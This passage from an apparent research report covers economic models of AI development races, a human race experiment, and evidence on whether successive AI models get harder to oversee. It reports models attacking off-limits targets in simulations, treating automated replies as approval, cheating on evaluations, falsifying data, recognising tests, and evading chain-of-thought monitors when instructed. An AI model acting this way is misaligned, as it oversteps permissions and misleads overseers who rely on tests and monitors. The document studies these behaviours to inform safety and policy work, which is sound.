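N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first part is discounting, the second arises because the developers share the hazard, and the third is the contest for the prize.

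Gan then works out how fast the developers would go if one or both of the obstacles peculiar to racing disappeared. (The 37 months in the second row come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts in full the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
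| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first achieves 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would achieve, so the contest appears to account for about 91% of the gap. If the shared-hazard problem is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39%. The contest's share depends on the order because the two obstacles multiply each other. The average across the two orders is 65%.

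These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates for real companies. Gan assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then set the contest's strength to the level needed to explain that choice. The 7.5% is therefore the remainder that discounting and shared hazard did not explain. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. With a risk of 25% instead, the hurdle for a racing developer falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%.

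If the risk is below about 12%, discounting and shared hazard alone would push developers past the assumed speed, so the contest would not be needed to explain that speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. Those surveys did not ask about a takeoff as fast as this one, which would presumably be more dangerous. Still, if the researchers' figures are right, the contest is not the main obstacle, at least in this model.

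The common rule is also extreme, because devoting 0.06% of computing power to capability research for almost six years is close to stopping that research. A rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months would, at best, lower the risk from 75% to 47%.

One developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. If one drops to 0.06% and the other two adjust, those two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule achieves. On these assumptions, a delay like Anthropic's reduces the risk somewhat but doesn't lead the rest of the industry to match it.

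### More developers and fewer resources each

In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe rises from 53% with two developers to 75% with three and 81% with four. The hurdle also rises, from 5.0% to 8.3% to 10.6%. These calculations assume that each new developer brings its own computing power, as a rich company entering the industry would.

An industry can also fragment without growing, when the same engineers and chips are spread over more companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that is also not peer reviewed, models this case. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) In the model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Fragmentation shifts more of the industry's fixed resources towards speed and makes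 disaster more likely if any company reaches AGI.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that each company can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A company in such a race is in the same position as Fernhill with its 60% risk, because staying out would only let another company build AGI instead.

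Their remedies include mergers, limits on resources, ways for companies to commit themselves, and a cautious public developer that enters the race. Each improves welfare only in some circumstances. Mergers can also let companies charge more because they face fewer competitors, a drawback that a model of racing can leave out. Gan leaves customers out of the developers' payoffs and refers readers to other work on the wider balance of growth and risk, including *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman.

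### When companies would slow down by themselves

Real developers can change their pace from month to month while watching each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), also a preprint, examines when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

Each company continuously chooses how fast to advance its capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum speed). A safety threshold, representing the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. If either exceeds it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. When the companies pace, they both stay exactly at the threshold as it rises.

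A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. This yields two cutoffs for the hazard:

- If both companies race instead of pacing, each gains extra profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than that, racing together is worth more than pacing together, and lasting restraint is impossible.
- If one company slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α. When the hazard is higher than that, a company gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does, so all-out racing cannot last.

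Both racing and pacing can persist when the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how much the rising danger reduces the payoff from racing, lies between the cutoffs. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the discount rate is 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. Two companies that are level would each earn 0.40 for every unit of current profit if both paced, and about 0.34 if both raced. But if its rival is determined to race, a company with a small lead gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing straight away, so it races. Both companies then earn less and face more danger than if both had paced.

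Between Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs, a company does better by pacing if it expects its rival to pace. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, to which people often compare such races, because in that game each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, also disputes the comparison. The situation between the cutoffs is more hopeful because the companies need assurance about each other more than they need a change of motive.

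Faster safety work also helps. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, speeding up safety work from g = 0.5 to g = 0.75 lowers the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, and all-out racing can no longer last.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival sees a company's progress only after a delay. If the delay is long, a company that cheats can build a big lead before anyone responds. In this version of the game, each company paces until it discovers that the other has stopped pacing, then races forever. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay, and above the upper cutoff it survives any delay. Between the cutoffs, it holds only if the delay is short enough. Applied to the same example with a constant hazard, the model's formula gives a longest tolerable delay about four times as long at a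 hazard of 0.8 as at 0.6.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find knowledge of rivals dangerous. The results differ because they depend on what a company can do with that knowledge. In a race with a single choice, learning that a rival is close behind only gives the leader a reason to take more risk. When the race continues and either company can punish a breach, being able to see the rival makes restraint safe. The AI industry looks more like the second case because developers release models repeatedly and react to one another, though a last sprint to a decisive breakthrough would look more like the first.

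The weakest assumption is that both companies know exactly where the safety threshold lies. Nobody can yet measure capability and control on one scale, so two real companies could disagree about whether they had crossed the threshold. Each might then mistake the other's honest judgement for a breach and start to race.

### People in a simplified race

These results all assume that players calculate well. In the preprint *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how ordinary people behave. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and analysed the choices of 338. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, helped fund the work.

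Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round both chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Players earned points worth two pence each:

| Choices in a round | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 | 1 |
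| First Unsafe, second Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Both Unsafe | 2 | 2 |

The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Even at 90%, the temptation to play Unsafe was strong. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the race and brings only a 10% chance of a setback. It earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for always playing Safe. But if both players always choose Unsafe, each earns fewer than seven points on average.

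Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

A third group, with a maximum risk of 10%, joined the study later and chose Unsafe 64% of the time. We can learn little about races to disaster from this result, because at that maximum two players who always choose Unsafe for nine rounds expect about 61 points each, slightly more than the 59 they would get by always choosing Safe.

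The other findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns after seeing the data. The clearest pattern was that players tended to imitate their opponents. The odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high when the opponent had just chosen it, in a model that controlled for the player's own last move and position. The link was weaker in the mixed-effects model that the researchers had planned in advance, where it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

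The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that people who fell behind chose Unsafe more often. This finding applies to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. It was statistically significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another that left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). In simpler versions, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead choosing Unsafe slightly more often.

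Another limitation is that a setback in the game hurt only the winner. In Gan's model, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a disaster at one company ruins its rivals too, which is what makes AI races frightening. Online volunteers playing for a few pounds also may not behave like executives with boards and shareholders. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads between competitors, and hardly any to the claim that falling behind causes it.

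### What a remedy must change

The models' conclusions differ on many points, but in each, at least one of these changes makes a developer more willing to slow down: a smaller reward for being first, a larger loss to the developer itself from a disaster, or better information about what rivals are doing.

Shrinking the prize for winning reduces the risk most directly. In the two-team race, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. In Gan's baseline, making the contest half as sensitive to a head start cuts it from 75% to 49%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. None of these models can show how much real owners and investors reward whoever arrives first. A rule that slows everyone equally leaves the prize as large as before but stops speed from deciding who gets it. A company that secretly broke the rule could still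 improve its chances, so the rule needs policing.

The developer's own loss works in much the same way. Suppose each team in the two-team race lost an extra 1 in a disaster, as much as success is worth. Overtaking would then be riskier for the rival, and the same derivation gives a safety level of 2Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, Fernhill could raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8, which reduces the risk to 20%, as halving enmity did. Insurance and legal liability are ways to impose such a loss. But a company can't pay more than it has, and a court can't collect anything after a catastrophe that destroys the company. The developer therefore has to bear the loss before a disaster, for example through insurance premiums.

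The most useful information for rivals is how fast each company is moving, and they need it while they can still respond. Evidence that a company has good safeguards doesn't show its speed. Gan makes this point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which six companies promised controls and audits but no limit on speed. If all three developers in the model raised safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25%, they would race harder, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, the risk would be 4%.

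Gan also considers full openness, in which every developer immediately publishes its capability findings. Nobody could then get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing it. In practice, publication takes time and companies keep some research private, which would restore some of the competition. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors, whom Gan's model leaves out.

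## Safety tests on successive AI models

The models of competition assume that careless development can end in disaster, but they can't show whether AI systems become harder to oversee as they improve. Researchers can test this by giving weaker and stronger AI models the same task and comparing what they do.

### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

People can't check every step a fast agent takes. One proposed solution is scalable oversight, in which a weaker, trusted AI system supervises a stronger, untrusted one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in capability between the two systems. They had up to 14 language models play each other at four games. In each game, one player, called the Guard, tries to oversee, and the other, called Houdini, tries to get past it.

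They scored the players with Elo ratings, a system devised for chess, in which only the difference between two ratings matters:

probability that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. A Guard 100 points ahead wins 64% of games, and one 400 points behind wins about 9%.

Each model has two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Engels and colleagues compared both with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expect skill at a game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, rise steadily with general capability, and then level off once there is nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses. The steepness of that rise in each role shows which side benefits when both improve.

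| Game | The Guard's task | Side that gains more from general capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the killer among them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side in an argument between two models | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots a fault hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guard | 9.4% |

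A 400-point gap in general capability means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. Oversight mostly fails when the gap is that large. This includes debate, where the judge is right only about half the time, as they would be if they tossed a coin.

The third column is more encouraging because it shows that in three of the four games, overseers would do better if both sides became more capable by the same amount. Even in Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often only because more of their hidden faults worked, and the faults were no harder to spot. These games suggest that oversight gets harder when the overseer falls behind, but they don't support the claim that it gets harder at every higher level of capability.

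The success rates already assume that people use the best number of intermediate overseers. Once a Guard has approved a slightly stronger model, that model can become the next Guard. Suppose that in some game the Guard has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and that each point of general capability adds one point to either rating. A Guard overseeing a model 500 points more capable is then 300 points behind and has a 15% chance of success. With one intermediate overseer, halfway between them in capability, there are two games, and the Guard is 50 points behind in each. The Guard has a 43% chance of winning each game and an 18% chance of winning both. With three steps, the chance of overall success falls to 16%, because every step has to succeed.

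The main weakness is that results for a 400-point gap are extrapolated, since the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points. Engels and colleagues also told the models which role to play, and the resulting behavior may not resemble that of a model that misbehaves without being told to. In Wargames, a third model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. The experiments ended in April 2025, and the models tested are far weaker than those developers now need to oversee.

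### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has compared three successive OpenAI models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. AISI gave them difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be switched on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. It counted how often each model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise, corrupting software that other people install.

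Despite being told not to, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Other language models simulated the internet, so the attacks reached no real system.

This is the clearest evidence for the level claim, that more capable systems are harder to control. But completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and GPT-5.5 may have completed none partly because it lacked the skill. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity in Astra. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. It sometimes treated an automated reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

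The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, includes AISI results for two other sets of instructions. Astra's rate was 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 29.2% therefore applies only to one set of conditions, not to the model in general.

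In another AISI comparison, cheating was common but did not rise steadily from one OpenAI model to the next. AISI measured how often models cheated in cybersecurity tests by taking shortcuts or doing things that the rules prohibited. The Decoder reported rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. GPT-5.4's figure comes from 475 runs. If the other OpenAI models had about as many, chance alone could explain the differences between the three.

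### Tests on which the newer model behaves better

OpenAI's own tests point the other way from AISI's simulation. On nearly every measure of conduct in the system card, Astra did better than Sol:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second model's refusal to allow a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a barrier, such as a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
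| Attacked an off-limits system during an extremely hard exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace software, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

Apollo Research ran the last of these tests, with 100 runs for Sol and 10,000 for Astra. OpenAI ran the others, mostly without its normal safeguards. By default, users' agents receive a policy that tells them when to ask for approval. With that policy, Sol's rate in the workplace test was 8.0% and Astra's was 3.0%, so users would notice a smaller improvement than the table shows.

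In a simulated workspace, OpenAI also had each model redo the last step of 54,218 past tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. An AI monitor checked for conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. It flagged 73 of Sol's attempts and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. Astra did worse in one category, searching for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

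The monitor in this simulation judged misconduct from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out while it works. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than Sol's. The number of flags could therefore have fallen partly because the monitor missed some misconduct. This problem affects most of the tests in the table less, because they count the model's actions.

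These results are evidence against the idea that conduct always gets worse as capability rises, but they do not show that Astra needed less safety work than Sol. OpenAI had changed its methods between the two models, from the data used in pretraining to the scoring in reinforcement learning, where it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. Each column therefore reflects both a model's capability and the safety work done on it. To isolate the effect of capability, OpenAI would have to give a weaker and a stronger model the same safety training and compare them.

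A good result in one scenario also may not carry over to another. OpenAI's test with the off-limits system and AISI's simulation both gave Astra a very hard cybersecurity problem and a tempting target that it had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked the target in OpenAI's test but often did in AISI's simulation. OpenAI designed its test after the Hugging Face incident and acknowledges that the result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

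### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that how often a model recognised it was being tested had risen from 2% to 20.6%. A year later, Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the very high setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

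In the Codex simulation, Astra showed signs of this awareness in 9.6% of its attempts and Sol in 2.8%. To check whether this explained Astra's better behavior, OpenAI removed every task on which either model had shown such signs. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

That check can only remove awareness that a model writes down. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use without mentioning it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that awareness, some kinds of misconduct became modestly more common. This is better evidence than counting a model's remarks about being tested, because the researchers changed the awareness and observed what followed. The result comes from a model that is old by the standards of late 2026.

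A model that knows it is being tested can also look worse than it is. AISI could not rule out that Astra attacked in the simulation only because it had correctly worked out that nobody could be hurt, in which case the 29.2% figure overstates the danger. But a model that behaves badly whenever it believes nothing is real could do harm if that belief is wrong. In earlier incidents, models from other developers described parts of real systems as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

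As models more often recognize that they are being tested, changes in test scores become weaker evidence of how behavior in real use has changed. A developer could see the failure rate fall for three models in a row without knowing whether the models had become safer or better at spotting tests.

### Written reasoning as a check

Chains of thought give overseers a running account of why an agent acts as it does, which human employees rarely provide. They matter most when the agent's actions alone look innocent. For example, a model that deliberately does poor safety research may produce the same output as one that isn't good at it.

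Several OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that described this check as valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reported. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI accepts that the check has weakened and lists the decline alongside the improvement in alignment.

In one group of tests, a monitoring model read another model's chain of thought and answered a question about its conduct, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. Monitors did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Much of this gap arose because Astra wrote less, and it narrowed when their chains of thought were equally long. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, while those that saw everything generally did worse.

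A second group of tests measured how well models can control what they write while reasoning. OpenAI asked models to solve a problem while obeying a rule about their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought of similar length, GPT-5.5 obeyed in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. This skill is harmless in itself, but it is a warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide a plan.

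OpenAI then told the models to do a coding task while secretly sabotaging a copy of OpenAI's systems. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only the chain of thought. A sensitive monitor with the full record caught almost every attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice did less well, and sometimes failed to raise the top-priority alarm that pages the security team.

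These results show what Astra can do when someone instructs it to evade a monitor, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text on another subject. The danger may therefore be limited to tasks that a model can complete without writing down its reasoning. Unfortunately, AISI's evaluations suggest that the length of the tasks OpenAI's models can complete this way may have increased about tenfold.

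Outside experts also worried about Astra's design, which uses looped Transformers. These pass information through the same parts of a model repeatedly before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might extend the technique until no human could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard. OpenAI was quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but was still investigating what did.

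If later models show similar declines, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misconduct. It is looking for alternatives, including methods that read a model's internal activity directly. The newer model is harder to oversee by this measure, though not by measures of its conduct. The decline may come from training choices that OpenAI can change, in which case it could be reversed.

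### Fewer failures and higher risk

By Anthropic's own measures, Claude Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model when it appeared, but the company also considered it the greatest alignment risk. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer attributes this to Anthropic's observation that the model rarely failed, but that its failures could involve extremely capable and reckless actions.

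A new AI model can fail less often than its predecessor and still be riskier, because risk also depends on how much harm each failure does. Suppose a company's old model fails seriously in ten of every million tasks, causing an average of $10,000 in damage each time. Its new model fails in only two, but is capable enough to cause $1 million in damage each time. Expected damage per million tasks rises from $100,000 to $2 million.

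AI capability has risen fast. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to take over a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The test favoured the attackers because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

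Anthropic's risk ratings have edged upwards:

- Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of misconduct about as low as its predecessor's, with increases in some kinds, according to Anthropic.
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates its alignment risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 found no new concerning alignment properties compared with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic had rated "very low". thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the rating for Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".
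- For the later Claude Opus 5.5, the rating was "low".

The rise in the risk rating from "very low" to "low" is consistent with the level claim, but it is weak evidence. Anthropic grades its own models and uses words rather than numbers, so a reader can't tell whether the risk rose by 10% or tenfold. The assessors may also have become more cautious while the models stayed equally dangerous. Still, Anthropic sells these models, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate the increase, unless it hopes to profit from a reputation for candour.

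### What a test of the rate claim would need

All these tests compare levels of capability. According to the rate claim, Astra would have been easier to control if OpenAI had taken another year to build it, but nobody can tell from its scores whether that is true.

Engels and colleagues offer a formula that helps to show what is missing. If each round of oversight has a probability p of failing irreversibly, and a new round comes after every interval τ, the probability of still being in control at time t is

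P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If p is 10%, the chance of getting through seven rounds is about 48%. Seven rounds take a little over two years at one every four months, and seven years at one a year. The chance of surviving all seven is the same on both schedules unless the extra months make each round safer. If they cut p to 5%, the chance rises to about 70%. The rate claim therefore depends on whether p falls when developers have longer to prepare.

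A developer could test whether rapid progress makes AI systems harder to control by using copies of one finished model. It would randomly assign safety teams of similar size to work on their copies for either six weeks or six months, without making the copies more capable. An outside body such as AISI would then test every copy on scenarios that none of the teams had seen, and count serious failures and failures that monitors missed. If the six-month copies did no better, the claim that speed makes systems harder to control would be much weaker. A third group, with six weeks but four times the staff and computing power, would show whether extra resources can make up for less time.

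The experiment would still miss faults that appear only in more capable models. To catch those, the teams would have to apply what they had learned to the next model, and the outside body would have to test that model too. In a simpler, rougher version, an outsider could run the same hidden scenarios on Anthropic's current models at the beginning and end of its six-week delay. Without a comparison group, though, Anthropic might have made any improvement anyway.

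AI may also speed up safety work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. This is the most direct evidence in these tests that repairs need not proceed at a human pace. But those ten failures had already been identified. AISI regards finding new kinds of failure, ones that earlier models never showed, as an "urgent and open technical question".

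Results like Anthropic's would count against the rate claim only if they included how long each repair took, with and without AI, and how well it held up in unfamiliar situations. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled in a year, so as a rough standard, safety work has kept up if finding and fixing a typical fault now takes half as long as it did a year earlier. If only the fixing has become faster, safety work probably hasn't kept up.

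## Trends in capability and safeguards, and expert forecasts

Capability is easier to track over time than safety work, because researchers can give old and new models the same tasks and compare the scores. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index both show that capability has risen fast for years. Judging whether it is now rising faster than before depends heavily on Anthropic's internal data, most of which is not public.

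### The length of task a model can complete

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. METR gives a model many software tasks that people have also attempted, then fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If k is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model completes 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model takes, which may be much less than 12 hours.

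Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon doubled slightly more than twice a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, then quadrupled in six months, which looks like a clear acceleration.

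However, METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If GPT-5's three-hour estimate is exact, the low end implies a doubling time of about seven months, longer than before, and the high end implies about six weeks. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR couldn't determine the upper limit of its ability. Lee concludes that the acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

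Cheating makes newer models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected such attempts more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR published updated measurements on 20 November 2026, using much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the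 designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who is sceptical about rapid adoption, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the older graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. METR scored every task automatically, few tasks penalized mistakes, and none required a model to interact with other agents. He also objects that METR's human times come from a small and biased sample. This objection weakens the horizon estimates more than the trend. If every human time were double the true value, correcting the times would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The trend would be wrong only if the error varied with task length, which is possible because METR had to estimate human times more often for long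 tasks than for short ones.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends less on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty for each test and a capability for each model, so it can compare models that took different tests. GPT-4 scores about 126, o1 142, GPT-5 150, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, 167.

From GPT-4 to o1, the best score on the index rose by about 9 points a year. Since late 2024 it has risen by 14 points a year, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. On this measure, progress sped up around 2024 and has sped up only slightly since, if at all.

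A steady rise on the index still means exponential growth in what models can do. The writer Ramez Naam explains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of METR's stricter horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. At 14 points a year, that horizon doubles about every four months, the same pace METR had found.

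OpenAI has released another series, on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model that typically gives the correct next fragment a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but has improved a great deal since GPT-5.3. Models became far more capable during that flat period, thanks to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so perplexity misses much of what matters. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of text. If the improvement is real, pretraining, the stage that Anthropic has postponed, is again an important source of progress.

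### How much AI speeds up AI research

The main evidence for a recent acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for signs that AI was accelerating the company's research. METR estimated that the pace in October 2026 was twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

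Part of that acceleration comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that with public models alone, one can argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. This would help explain why its own index sped up so much more than the industry's best score, since a company that starts behind can improve quickly for a while without moving the frontier any faster.

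METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It also considered a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough, but these couldn't explain why the acceleration had lasted so long, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano disagree, at least in emphasis. Naam reports their finding that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

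Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also says its estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

Employees' own estimates are far higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought in informal polls. Even if employees write code 12 times as fast, their experiments may also take just as long to run as before.

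Anthropic has also measured the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is two years of progress in one. These statements are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, because the remaining 74% would take as long as before. Claude does help with the rest, so the real effect could be larger. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read its November report as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

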